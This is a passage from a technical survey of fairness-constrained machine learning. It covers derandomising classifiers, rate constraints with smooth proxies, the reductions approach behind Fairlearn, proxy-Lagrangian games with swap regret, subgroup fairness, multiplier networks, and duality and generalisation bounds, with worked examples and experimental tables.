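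Other methods keep the mixture and replace the random draw with a fixed rule. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier gives a positive answer on input $x$. The usual rule is to answer yes whenever $f(x)$ exceeds one half, which is a majority vote weighted by the models' probabilities in the mixture. This gives the most accurate predictions if the true label is positive with probability $f(x)$, but it can badly distort the rates that the constraints control. If $f(x)=0.51$ for everyone, the randomised classifier approves 51% of applicants and the vote approves all of them. With only two models, the vote always copies the more probable one, so it would reduce the mixture of 51% A and 49% B to A.

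Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta analyse a rule that preserves the rates much better. A hash function turns an applicant's data into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same data. The classifier approves the applicant if $f(x)$ is at least that number. Among many applicants with $f(x)=0.7$, about 70% are approved, and anyone who reapplies with the same data gets the same answer. The error in the rates shrinks as the data spread over more distinct values. For one rate and 100,000 equally likely values, their bound implies that the error is below about 0.007 with 95% probability.

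Hashing cannot work when many people have identical data. If 20% of applicants have the same recorded features and the randomised classifier approves half of them, any deterministic rule must approve all or none of them. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta prove that some rate will be off by at least $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that randomised classifiers can systematically outperform deterministic ones on general performance measures when data are concentrated in this way. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) converts randomised classifiers into deterministic ones without weakening its error guarantee for several families of spread-out data, including the normal distribution.

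The bigger objection to hashing is that it treats nearly identical people differently. A spammer can defeat a hashed filter by adding a space to each copy, since every variant gets a new number. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, made this objection precise. They measure unfairness by how much more the answers for two people differ than the distance between them justifies. For a dataset of any size, they construct a case where the randomised classifier is perfectly fair by this measure and the hashed version is almost as unfair as a coin toss for every pair of people.

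They also analyse the opposite extreme, drawing one threshold at random and always using it for everyone. This fully preserves fairness between similar people, on average over the choice of threshold, but the rates can be far from the intended ones. When $f(x)=0.51$ for everyone, a single threshold approves either all applicants or none. Their compromise is a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give nearby inputs the same number. It approximately preserves both the rates and the fairness, but someone has to decide which people count as similar, and a suitable hash must exist for that measure of similarity.

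Another compromise, from Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, is variable binning. It divides the inputs into groups of similar cases, orders the cases in each group by a score, and assigns consecutive stretches of that order to the models in proportion to their probabilities. They compared it with hashing and thresholding on six datasets. One task required true positive rates for a protected group to lie within 0.01 of those for the whole population at four false positive rates. On test data about law students taking the bar exam, thresholding shifted the gap by up to 0.11, hashing by up to 0.03 and variable binning by up to 0.02. Even the two smaller shifts are larger than the gap that the constraint allowed.

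The second task was regression, where the distribution of the model's outputs for the protected group had to match the distribution for everyone, again to within 0.01. On comments from Wikipedia, variable binning changed the difference between the two distributions by up to 0.18 on test data, twice as much as averaging the models' outputs did, while hashing changed it by 0.01. So variable binning, which treats similar cases more consistently than hashing, can undo most of the constraint's intended effect.

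A deterministic version also needs its own guarantee on new data. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) explains why a guarantee for the random draw does not carry over directly. A majority vote makes at most twice as many errors as the random draw makes on average, so an upper limit on the draw's error rate gives an upper limit for the vote. But a fairness gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, and limiting a difference requires both an upper and a lower limit on each rate. The factor of two supplies only the upper limit. The paper therefore derives a separate bound for the vote, which a training algorithm can compute from its data and minimise directly.

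## Fairness constraints that count decisions

The regret argument works for constraints of any form, but it assumes that the model player can respond to them. A network trained by gradient descent cannot respond to a constraint on how many people get a yes or a no, because that count does not change smoothly with the network's parameters.

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) calls such a requirement a rate constraint, meaning a limit on how often a classifier makes a given decision on a given set of examples. It can keep the approval rate for men close to the rate for women, or require the classifier to find at least 80% of the positive examples in each country. It can also limit churn, the share of cases in which a new classifier disagrees with the one it replaces. Developers can measure churn and approval rates on unlabelled data too,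 because neither depends on the true answers.

Two fairness requirements recur in this work, the 80% rule and equal opportunity. The 80% rule has several versions. The one from Cotter and colleagues above uses the minority's share of all positive predictions, whereas the US employment guideline requires each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires half of 1,000 majority applicants and half of 100 minority applicants satisfies the guideline, but only 9% of the hires are from the minority. Equal opportunity requires the classifier to approve people whose correct answer is yes at similar rates in every group.

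### Why a count gives training no direction

A classifier usually computes a score for each person and approves everyone whose score is above zero. A tiny change in the parameters moves every score a little, but the number of approvals stays the same unless someone's score crosses zero. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined where the count jumps. In gradient descent-ascent, the multiplier player would keep raising the multiplier while the constraint was violated, but the model's update would multiply it by a gradient of zero, so raising it would have no effect.

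The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smooth function of the scores. One choice is the hinge, $\max\{0, 1+\text{score}\}$, which is never below the count it replaces. Suppose a classifier may approve at most 20% of 100 applicants. It approves ten with scores of 3 and rejects the rest with scores of −2. The true approval rate is 10%, well under the limit, but the average hinge value is $10\times4/100=0.4$, so the smoothed constraint is violated.

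A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, can err in the opposite direction. If the classifier approves 30 applicants with scores of 0.1 and rejects 70 with scores of −5, the average sigmoid value is 0.16, so the classifier satisfies the smoothed constraint even though it approves 30% of applicants.

If both players use the smoothed constraint, an equilibrium of their game satisfies that constraint rather than the one in the rule. But only the model player needs a gradient, while the multiplier player needs just the constraint's value. Cotter and colleagues therefore let the multiplier player keep using the count of real decisions. Agarwal and colleagues avoid needing the count's gradient by turning the model step into a standard classification problem.

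### Fairness as a reweighted classification problem

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) covers two main definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires every group's approval rate to equal the overall rate. Equalised odds applies the same requirement separately to people whose correct answer is yes and people whose correct answer is no. The method replaces each equality with a pair of inequalities that leave a small allowance for sampling error. It can handle any definition that is linear in rates over sets of people that don't depend on the classifier. This excludes calibration, which concerns the people who receive a particular prediction.

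Once the multipliers are fixed, the Lagrangian is a sum over training examples, and each example has one cost for a yes and another for a no. Without constraints a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Under demographic parity, the multipliers add the following amount to the cost of approving someone in group $a$:

$$\delta_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}-\sum_{b}\lambda_b.$$

Here $p_a$ is the group's share of the data, and $\lambda_a$ is the multiplier on "approved too often" minus the multiplier on "approved too rarely". Suppose group A makes up 80% of the data and group B 20%, and the only positive multiplier is 0.1, on approving B too rarely. Then $\lambda_B=-0.1$, which lowers the loss for approving someone in B by 0.4 and raises the loss for approving someone in A by 0.1.

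Only the difference between an example's two costs matters. The model player can therefore give each example a weight equal to that difference, label it with the cheaper answer, and minimise the weighted number of errors:

| Group | Correct answer | Weight at price 0.1 | Weight at price 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A | no | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| B | yes | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B | no | 0.6 | 0.2, relabelled as yes |

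With a multiplier of 0.1, wrongly rejecting someone in B is penalized more than twice as heavily as wrongly approving them. At 0.3, the model player does better by approving everyone in B, whatever the correct answer. Any training program that accepts weighted examples can solve the model player's problem without information about fairness or group membership.

The multiplier player uses exponentiated gradient, an update that multiplies where gradient ascent adds. It keeps a running total $s_k$ for each constraint and sets

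$$\lambda_k=R\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $R$ is the cap on the sum of the multipliers. After each round, $s_k$ rises in proportion to the violation of constraint $k$, or falls in proportion to the slack. The 1 in the denominator stands for the part of the cap that the player leaves unused.

In each round, the algorithm computes the multipliers, trains a classifier on the reweighted data and adds it to the mixture. It then calculates how much each player could gain by deviating from its average play so far. The multiplier player's best deviation is either to set every multiplier to zero or to give the most violated constraint's multiplier the full value of the cap and set the rest to zero. Finding the model player's best deviation requires one more training run against the average multipliers. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen tolerance,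 $\nu$.

### What the reduction guarantees

The resulting randomised classifier has an error rate within $2\nu$ of the best feasible one, and it exceeds each constraint by at most $(1+2\nu)/R$. Both bounds hold on the training data. New data adds sampling error, which is larger for small groups. To prove the bound on violations, suppose the classifier exceeds a constraint by $v$. The multiplier player could then assign the whole cap $R$ to that constraint's multiplier, raising the Lagrangian to at least $Rv$. At an approximate equilibrium, that value can exceed the best feasible error by at most $2\nu$. An error rate is at most 1, so $Rv\le1+2\nu$.

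This proof does not use strict feasibility, which a pair of inequalities requiring exactly equal rates cannot satisfy. However, it requires a much higher cap, about 100 to limit the violation to about 0.01. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) deals with equalities directly. It argues that existing approximation and generalisation guarantees do not apply to them, and develops a theory of how well they carry over to new data.

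For demographic parity with $G$ groups, the algorithm stops after at most $16R^2\ln(2G+1)/\nu^2$ rounds. With two groups, a cap of $R=100$ and a tolerance of $\nu=0.01$, the bound is about 2.6 billion rounds, each with two training runs. Going from two groups to 50 would less than triple the bound. Like the earlier regret bounds, this is a worst case, and the stopping test can end the algorithm far sooner on easier problems.

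The guarantee also assumes that the model player finds the classifier with the fewest weighted errors. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. The multiplier player, however, still measures the trained classifier's actual decisions.

### The reduction in experiments and in Fairlearn

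Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: US incomes, criminal reoffending, law students' bar exam results and Dutch occupations. The datasets had between 7,918 and 60,420 examples, and a quarter of the examples were held out for testing. On test data the method matched or beat three earlier ones, within statistical uncertainty. One of the earlier methods, which adjusts a finished classifier's output, removed nearly all of the disparity, but it sometimes had a higher error rate, and it needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision. Another, which changes the weights of the training examples once, before training, often left a substantial disparity.

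Most of the methods reduced unfairness substantially with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch data were an exception, with the largest relative rise in errors. The loss depends on how strongly a fairness requirement conflicts with accuracy in the dataset, so these results do not show that it is small in general.

The method's code was published as Fairlearn, an open-source library. Besides the randomised classifier, the method has a version called grid search, which trains one deterministic classifier for each of a range of multiplier values and lets the user choose among them. *FIFA* (2022), which adapts the method to imbalanced data, builds on Fairlearn's grid search. In the original experiments, grid search came very close to the randomised classifier on test data, although it sometimes missed the lowest disparities in training. Grid search becomes impractical as the number of groups grows,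 because it has to search along more dimensions. Demographic parity needs one dimension for two groups and three for four groups, while equalised odds needs six for four groups.

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the scheme to classifiers with more than two classes and to several fairness definitions at once. The game is otherwise the same, with capped multipliers, a reweighted training problem in each round and a randomised classifier at the end. However, some fairness definitions contradict one another, and when no classifier can satisfy all the chosen definitions, the original guarantee is vacuous.

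### The proxy-Lagrangian

Retraining a classifier in every round is reasonable for logistic regression but not for a large network. The proxy-Lagrangian of Cotter and colleagues keeps the small gradient steps and gives the two players different functions. For each constraint function $g_i$, the designer chooses a smooth proxy $\tilde g_i$ that is never below it, such as the hinge version. The model player minimises

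$$\mathcal L_\theta(\theta,\lambda)=\lambda_0\,g_0(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,\tilde g_i(\theta),$$

while the multiplier player maximises

$$\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta,\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta).$$

The objective now has its own weight, $\lambda_0$, and all $m+1$ weights are non-negative and sum to one. If the model violates a constraint, the multiplier player does best to put all the weight on the worst violation. If every constraint has slack, the best choice is to put it all on the objective, which gives a payoff of zero. A high $\lambda_0$ therefore means the multiplier player is treating the current model as feasible.

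The game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2, a true constraint value of −0.1 and a proxy value of 0.4. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the constraint to the objective lowers the value the model player minimizes by 0.02 and raises the value the multiplier player maximizes by 0.01. Both players gain, which is impossible in a zero-sum game, so von Neumann's theorem no longer applies. Nash equilibria still exist, but finding one in this class of games is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems. Cotter and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker equilibrium that still yields a nearly feasible model.

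### Why the multiplier player needs low swap regret

Ordinary regret compares a player's record with one fixed choice. Swap regret compares it with the best rule of the form "whenever you chose this, choose that instead". The player may use a different replacement for each of its options, but must apply the same replacements in every round. If a rule $M$ moves the weight on each option to its replacement, or divides it among several, the swap regret per round is

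$$\max_M\frac1T\sum_t\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta^{(t)},M\lambda^{(t)})-\frac1T\sum_t\mathcal L_\lambda(\theta^{(t)},\lambda^{(t)}).$$

The proxy method needs this stronger standard because of how it builds its randomised model. It draws the model from round $t$ with a probability proportional to $\lambda_0^{(t)}$, so models that the multiplier player treated as infeasible rarely appear. With more than one constraint, low ordinary regret does not ensure that the models it does draw are feasible. Consider two rounds:

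| Round | All weight on | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the objective | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | constraint 2 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The multiplier player's total payoff is 1. Any fixed choice would have earned 0, so the player has no ordinary regret. But only the first model has a positive $\lambda_0$, so the method always draws that model, which violates constraint 1 by one unit. The player does have positive swap regret, because choosing constraint 1 every time it chose the objective would have earned 2.

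The same swap proves the general bound. Let $\bar\lambda_0$ be the average weight on the objective and $\bar\theta$ the randomised model. Moving that weight to constraint $i$ in every round would raise the average payoff by exactly $\bar\lambda_0\,\mathbb E[g_i(\bar\theta)]$. If the swap regret is at most $\varepsilon_\lambda$, no swap can gain more than that, so

$$\mathbb E[g_i(\bar\theta)]\le\frac{\varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_0}.$$

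This bounds the true count rather than the proxy. To achieve low swap regret, the algorithm keeps a table with a row and a column for each of the $m+1$ options. Each column contains the current proportions for replacing one option with the others. The player chooses weights that these replacements leave unchanged, then updates the table multiplicatively according to the constraint values.

### Only models that satisfy the proxies count as rivals

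The guarantee for the objective is weaker. The multiplier player could always have put its weight on the objective and earned zero, so its average payoff is at least $-\varepsilon_\lambda$. The proxies are never below the true constraints, so the penalty terms in the model player's cost also average at least $-\varepsilon_\lambda$. The model player did nearly as well as it would have done with any fixed model $\theta^*$. To turn this into a statement about the objective alone, the proof needs the penalty terms at $\theta^*$ to be zero or negative. They are certain to be so only if $\theta^*$ satisfies the proxy constraints. With $\varepsilon_\theta$ for the model player's ordinary regret, the result is

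$$\mathbb E[g_0(\bar\theta)]\le\min_{\theta^*:\;\tilde g_i(\theta^*)\le0\text{ for all }i}g_0(\theta^*)+\frac{\varepsilon_\theta+\varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_0}.$$

This comparison excludes any model that satisfies the real rule but fails the hinge version, however accurate it is. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is therefore no better than the one for smoothing both players' constraints. They expect the proxy game to do better in practice because more models satisfy the true constraints than satisfy the proxies, which gives training more models to choose from.

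Dividing by $\bar\lambda_0$ can also make the bounds loose. If some model satisfies every proxy with a margin of 0.1, the objective has a range of 1, and both regrets are 0.01, then the theory guarantees only that $\bar\lambda_0$ is at least 0.073. The true constraints could then be violated by as much as 0.14. The convergence proof for gradient steps assumes that the objective and the proxies are convex, which holds for linear models with hinge losses but not for neural networks. Because of these two limits, the experimental evidence for this method matters more than the theorem.

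### The Adult experiment

Cotter and colleagues tested the proxy game on UCI Adult, a set of US census records with 14 features such as age, education and occupation. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained linear models on 120 binary features derived from those 14, set aside a fifth of the 32,561 training records for validation, and tested on another 16,281 records.

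The four constraints covered women, men, black people and white people. Each required the model to give a positive prediction to the group's high earners, those who earned over $50,000, at least 95% as often as to high earners overall. One version used hinge constraints for both players, and the other used them only for the model player. Each run saved 100 snapshots, which the linear program from the previous section reduced to a mixture of three. The last four columns of the table of test results give each group's rate as a percentage of the overall rate.

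| Method | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxy game | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

When both players used the hinge, the model went further than the rule required. Black high earners received positive predictions 11% more often than high earners overall, although the rule allowed up to 5% less often. This overshoot raised the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. Each error rate has a standard error below 0.3 points on a test set of this size, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but this is a single comparison on one dataset with linear models.

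The proxy game matched the unconstrained error rate but narrowly missed the 95% threshold for women and for black people. Both figures were exactly 95.0% on the training data, which left no margin, so a small difference between training and test data was enough to violate the constraints. The hinge version passed only because it overshot the threshold, which gave it an accidental safety margin. A designer could require 96% in training, or give the multiplier player a second dataset, a remedy that some of the same researchers proposed soon afterwards.

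### Too many groups to list

A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint for each group and still treat some combination of the groups very badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population divided equally by race and sex, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people, but no black women.

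Adding a constraint for each combination soon becomes unmanageable, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues instead constrain every group that a simple rule can pick out, such as a threshold on a weighted sum of attributes. They multiply the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and limit the product. With a limit of 0.01, the rate for a group that makes up 5% of the population may differ from the overall rate by up to 20 percentage points. A group smaller than 1% can never violate the limit. Some such exemption is unavoidable, because a dataset contains too few members of a tiny group to estimate its rate.

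One multiplier per group would be far too many to store, so Kearns and colleagues reverse the roles in the reductions method. Their multiplier player, the Auditor, gives its best reply in each round by finding the group with the largest violation and setting that group's multiplier to the cap and all others to zero. Their model player, the Learner, must keep its regret low. It retrains in each round against the sum of all past multipliers plus random noise, a method known as Follow the Perturbed Leader. The noise stops an opponent from exploiting predictable replies.

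The Auditor's search is a learning problem. If some rule based on protected attributes predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance, then the people it picks out, or everyone else, are treated differently from the population as a whole. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is as hard as a standard learning problem that has no efficient solution in the worst case, even for simple rules. But ordinary learning programs often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case, so they can serve as auditors. Such an auditor can miss an unfairly treated group, so a clean audit does not prove that the classifier is fair.

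The method with a bound on its number of rounds is impractical. For 2,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 6.6 million rounds, each with many training runs. Kearns and colleagues instead ran their experiments with fictitious play, in which each player gives its best reply to the other's average play so far. Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, but it was fast in practice. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, it approximately equalised false positive rates across groups defined by linear thresholds, and the classifiers remained useful.

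### A network that sets the prices

Fictitious play still has to search for the worst violation in every round, which is too slow for some problems. For example, a search engine may have to rank results fairly for each query while new queries keep arriving. If each query had its own multiplier, training might update that multiplier only once. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models*, replace the list of multipliers with a neural network that takes a description of a constraint, such as the features of a query, and outputs its multiplier. What the network learns from one constraint then also affects the multipliers for similar constraints.

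A network that is too small enforces a different requirement. In the extreme case it outputs the same price $\lambda$ for every constraint, and the Lagrangian becomes

$$g_0(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{j}g_j(\theta).$$

This is the Lagrangian of a problem with one constraint, that the average violation must not be positive. A group with ten points of slack can then offset another whose error rate is ten points too high. A linear model with non-negative features enforces constraints on a set of weighted averages in the same way. Narasimhan and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the model still satisfies something sensible when it can't satisfy every constraint.

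They tested the idea by training a linear classifier to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high crime rates. They defined 535 overlapping groups by the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian residents, and required each group's error rate to be at most 0.01 above the overall rate. The table gives averages over five runs. The violation is the 95th percentile across groups, so about 5% of the groups did worse. A negative number means the error rate at that percentile was below the limit.

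| Source of the multipliers | Training violation | Test violation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no constraints) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| One shared multiplier | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Linear model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| One hidden layer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Two hidden layers | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Three hidden layers | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Fictitious play (Kearns and colleagues) | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

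On the training data, larger networks enforced more of the individual constraints, and the largest did as well as fictitious play with an exhaustive search for the worst group. On test data, the three smallest multiplier models did no better than training without constraints, so at this percentile the graceful failure did not extend to new communities. The larger networks reduced test violations but raised the error rate from 0.15 to more than 0.2. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error rate of 0.3.

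A ranking experiment had a similar pattern. The 90th-percentile violation on new queries was 0.28 without constraints, 0.25 with a method that enforced fairness only on average, and 0.20 with one constraint per query. With per-query constraints, the 90th-percentile violation in training was 0.04.

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020 and published its peer reviews. One reviewer argued that the algorithm solves a different problem from the one posed. Satisfying the constraints on average is useless if each one stands for a separate emergency that a system must survive. Another reviewer pointed out that the main theorem assumes much of what it is meant to prove, because it measures violations only by what the multiplier network can penalise. Both criticisms are fair, though they matter less where a few small violations are tolerable.

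Newer work returns to enforcing each constraint individually. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) places a constraint on every possible data point and defines the multiplier as a function that assigns a value to each one. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) point out another weakness of multipliers, which is that a multiplier falls to zero where its constraint holds with slack, so nothing stops later training steps from breaking the constraint again. They train a second network whose output cannot be negative, and pull the constrained quantity towards that output even after the violations have disappeared.

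Wiedemann and colleagues' method removed every measured violation in all 100 runs of a test that required a fitted curve never to slope downwards. The plain Lagrangian did so in only two of 100 runs, though its remaining violations were mostly tiny. Their method fit the data slightly worse and took about 50% longer to train. They did not test fairness constraints. Because the method needs the gradient of the constrained quantity, a rate constraint would again require a smooth proxy.

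## Errors from limited models and finite data

The regret bounds apply to the training data and, for neural networks, to a mixture of models. Most people who train a network want a single model that meets its requirements on new data. Luiz Chamon, Alejandro Ribeiro and their co-authors have studied how far the game's solution can be from that goal. They split the error into two parts, one from the limited range of functions a network can represent and one from having only a sample of the data.

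### Requirements on the whole population

In this theory, the objective $g_0$ and the constraint functions $g_i$ are averages over everyone the model will be used on, such as all future loan applicants. Nobody can compute these averages, so training replaces each one with an average over a sample. In unconstrained learning this usually works, because a model with a low loss on a large sample tends to have a low loss on the population too.

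This reasoning can fail when there are constraints. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two candidate models. The better model has a loss of 1/16 and only just satisfies both constraints. The other has a loss of 1/8 and satisfies both on every possible sample. Any nonzero sampling error makes the better model appear to violate one of the constraints, so solving the constrained problem on the sample returns the worse model, however much data there is. Loosening the constraints slightly would readmit the better model, but a designer rarely knows how much to loosen them.

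### How a flexible model closes the duality gap

In the two-model game above, drawing A or B at random closed a duality gap of 0.5. A deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input, can also close the gap if it is flexible enough to use A on half of the inputs and B on the rest. If each half is representative for both models, the combined model has a loss of 0.5 and a constraint value of 0.

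Such a split always exists if no single input has a positive probability. Lyapunov's theorem, a result about dividing up continuous distributions, proves this for any proportions and any finite number of averages. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* explains that the theorem removes the duality gap by making the set of attainable combinations of objective and constraint values convex, even when the losses are not. Strong duality needs only this set to be convex. Hashing, described earlier, makes a similar split in practice, but it fails when many people have identical data because the theorem's condition does not hold there.

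Chamon and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over a large class of functions under strict feasibility and either of two further conditions. One is that all the losses are convex in the model's output. The alternative allows non-convex losses but requires a finite set of labels, no concentration of probability on single inputs, and a class of functions that is decomposable. Decomposable means that the class also contains every function made by using one member on some inputs and another member on the rest. For regression, where the labels are continuous, they need a stronger continuity assumption, which *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* later removed. (Constrained reinforcement learning has a zero-gap theorem of its own, which a later section covers.)

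### From all functions to one network

A real network can represent only some of these functions. The theorem for networks makes four more assumptions:

1. Each loss changes by at most $M$ times the change in the model's output.
2. For all parameter settings at once, the sample average of each loss is within $\zeta$ of its population average, with probability $1-\delta$.
3. For every function in the class, some network's output is within $\nu$ of it on average. The class consists of the networks, all weighted averages of them, and the limits of such averages.
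4. Some network satisfies every constraint on the population with a margin of $M\nu+\gamma$, and some network satisfies every constraint on the sample with a margin of $\gamma$.

Let $p^*$ be the best objective that any feasible network achieves on the population, and $d^*$ the value when the multiplier player moves first. We bound the gap between them by tightening every constraint by $M\nu$. Let $\phi$ be the best function for the tightened problem. Some network lies within $\nu$ of $\phi$, and each of its losses is within $M\nu$ of the corresponding loss of $\phi$. So this network satisfies the original constraints, and its objective is at most $M\nu$ above that of $\phi$.

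Tightening the constraints has its own cost. Multipliers are prices, so it raises the best objective over all functions by at most $M\nu$ times $\|\tilde\lambda\|$, the sum of the tightened problem's multipliers. The multiplier player does at least as well against networks as against the larger class of functions, which gives

$$p^*-d^*\le(1+\|\tilde\lambda\|)\,M\nu.$$

The sampling error is simpler. For any fixed multipliers $\lambda$, replacing the population with the sample changes every network's Lagrangian by at most $(1+\|\lambda\|)\zeta$. If $\hat d^*$ is the highest dual value on the sample, the two errors together give

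$$|p^*-\hat d^*|\le(1+\Lambda)(M\nu+\zeta),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest sum of optimal multipliers among the versions of the problem in the proof. The theorem also states that some best reply to the sample's optimal multipliers violates each constraint on the population by at most $\zeta$. Both statements hold with probability at least $1-(3m+2)\delta$ for $m$ constraints.

When the losses lie between 0 and $B$, strict feasibility again limits the multipliers to $\Lambda\le B/\gamma$. With $B=1$ and a margin of $\gamma=0.1$, they can sum to up to 10. If $M\nu$ and $\zeta$ are both 0.01, the game's value is then guaranteed only to be within 0.22 of the true optimum. If the multipliers sum to 0.3, the bound is 0.026. This bound therefore depends heavily on how hard the constraints are to satisfy, whereas the bound on constraint violation depends only on the sample.

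### Which assumptions deep networks meet

Deep networks plausibly meet the capacity assumption. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, although $\nu$ is hard to determine for a particular network. The usual smooth losses also satisfy the first assumption if the network's outputs are bounded. Rate constraints violate it because counts change discontinuously. For these constraints, Chamon and colleagues use a sigmoid and add an assumption about the classifier's margin.

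The zero-gap result for non-convex losses assumes that no single input has positive probability. This is plausible for photographs and sensor readings, which rarely repeat exactly. The result does not strictly cover records made up of yes-or-no features, such as the version of Adult in the previous section, because these records do repeat. Strict feasibility depends on where the designer sets the constraint levels.

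The sampling assumption is the hardest one to use for deep networks. One way to satisfy it is through the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. For a class with VC dimension $d$ and a sample of $N$ examples, the error is

$$\zeta=B\sqrt{\frac1N\left[1+\ln\frac{4(2N)^d}{\delta}\right]}.$$

With $B=1$, $\delta=0.05$, $d=10$ and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.036. With a VC dimension of a million and a million examples, it is 3.8, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Real networks often generalise much better than such bounds suggest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

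A constraint on a small group makes the error larger because only that group's examples count towards it. If the group makes up 2% of the 100,000 examples, the simple model's error rises from 0.036 to 0.21. Chamon and colleagues conclude that scarce data are a reason to use looser constraints as well as simpler models.

### Good multipliers and an infeasible model

The theorem guarantees only that some best reply to the optimal multipliers is nearly feasible. In the two-model game, an algorithm could find the right multiplier, at which A and B tie, and still return the infeasible A. Chamon and colleagues prove that the last pair of model and multipliers has nearly the right Lagrangian value if the oracle for the model step is good enough. They note that the model in that pair may be far from feasible, so their guarantee for the model itself requires drawing it at random from all the models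 produced during the run.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, observed the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Each constraint limited the average change in the prediction when only the recorded gender or race changed. Even after the accuracy had settled, all but one of the constraints were each violated in 30–45% of iterations, and at least one constraint was violated in 85% of iterations. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore probably have given an infeasible model.

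Elenter and colleagues then prove that these violations must be small if the network is flexible enough. They assume that the losses are smooth and convex in the model's output, and that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Under these assumptions, the problem over all functions has exactly one best reply to each set of multipliers, so ties like the one between A and B cannot occur. The best reply to the optimal multipliers is the feasible optimum $\phi^*$, so a network that approximates all functions well should have constraint values close to those of $\phi^*$.

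For any best reply $\theta$ to the network's optimal multipliers $\lambda$, the theorem states that

$$\max_i|g_i(\theta)-g_i(\phi^*)|\le M\left[1+\frac{M\beta}{\sigma\mu}(1+\Lambda)\right]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu}{\mu}(1+\|\lambda\|)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper bound on the losses' curvature, $\mu$ is the objective's minimum curvature, and $\Lambda$ is the larger of the multiplier sums for the network and for the problem over all functions. The number $\sigma$ measures how independent the constraints are. If two constraints always moved together, $\sigma$ would be zero and the bound would be infinite. The theorem also assumes a stronger form of strict feasibility, in which some function satisfies each constraint by a larger margin than the best replies do.

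With one constraint and every constant and multiplier sum equal to 1, the bound is $6\sqrt\nu$. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.1 then requires $\nu$ below 0.0003, and halving the bound requires a network that approximates functions four times as closely. These conditions are demanding, and the convexity requirement excludes constraints that count decisions. Squared error is strongly convex, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is not strongly convex in a network's raw scores because it flattens out for confident predictions. The theorem does explain why a larger network can make the constrained problem easier as well as improve accuracy.

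The COMPAS experiment is consistent with this. Elenter and colleagues trained a two-layer network and compared the last model from a run with a random draw over the run's models. The two had similar accuracy and constraint values, and both were slightly less accurate than a network trained without constraints. Giving the network more capacity reduced the last model's largest violation by up to a factor of ten. The violations were frequent but small, which may be acceptable for a fairness gap but not for a limit that a model must never exceed.

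### When a requirement is an equality

Many fairness definitions require two rates to be equal. An equality can be written as two opposite inequalities without changing the Lagrangian, because the difference between their multipliers acts as a single multiplier that may be negative. But no model can satisfy both inequalities strictly, so the theorem above, which requires strict feasibility, does not apply. Allowing a small tolerance makes strict feasibility possible again, but it can change the solution, and a very small tolerance can make the problem numerically unstable.

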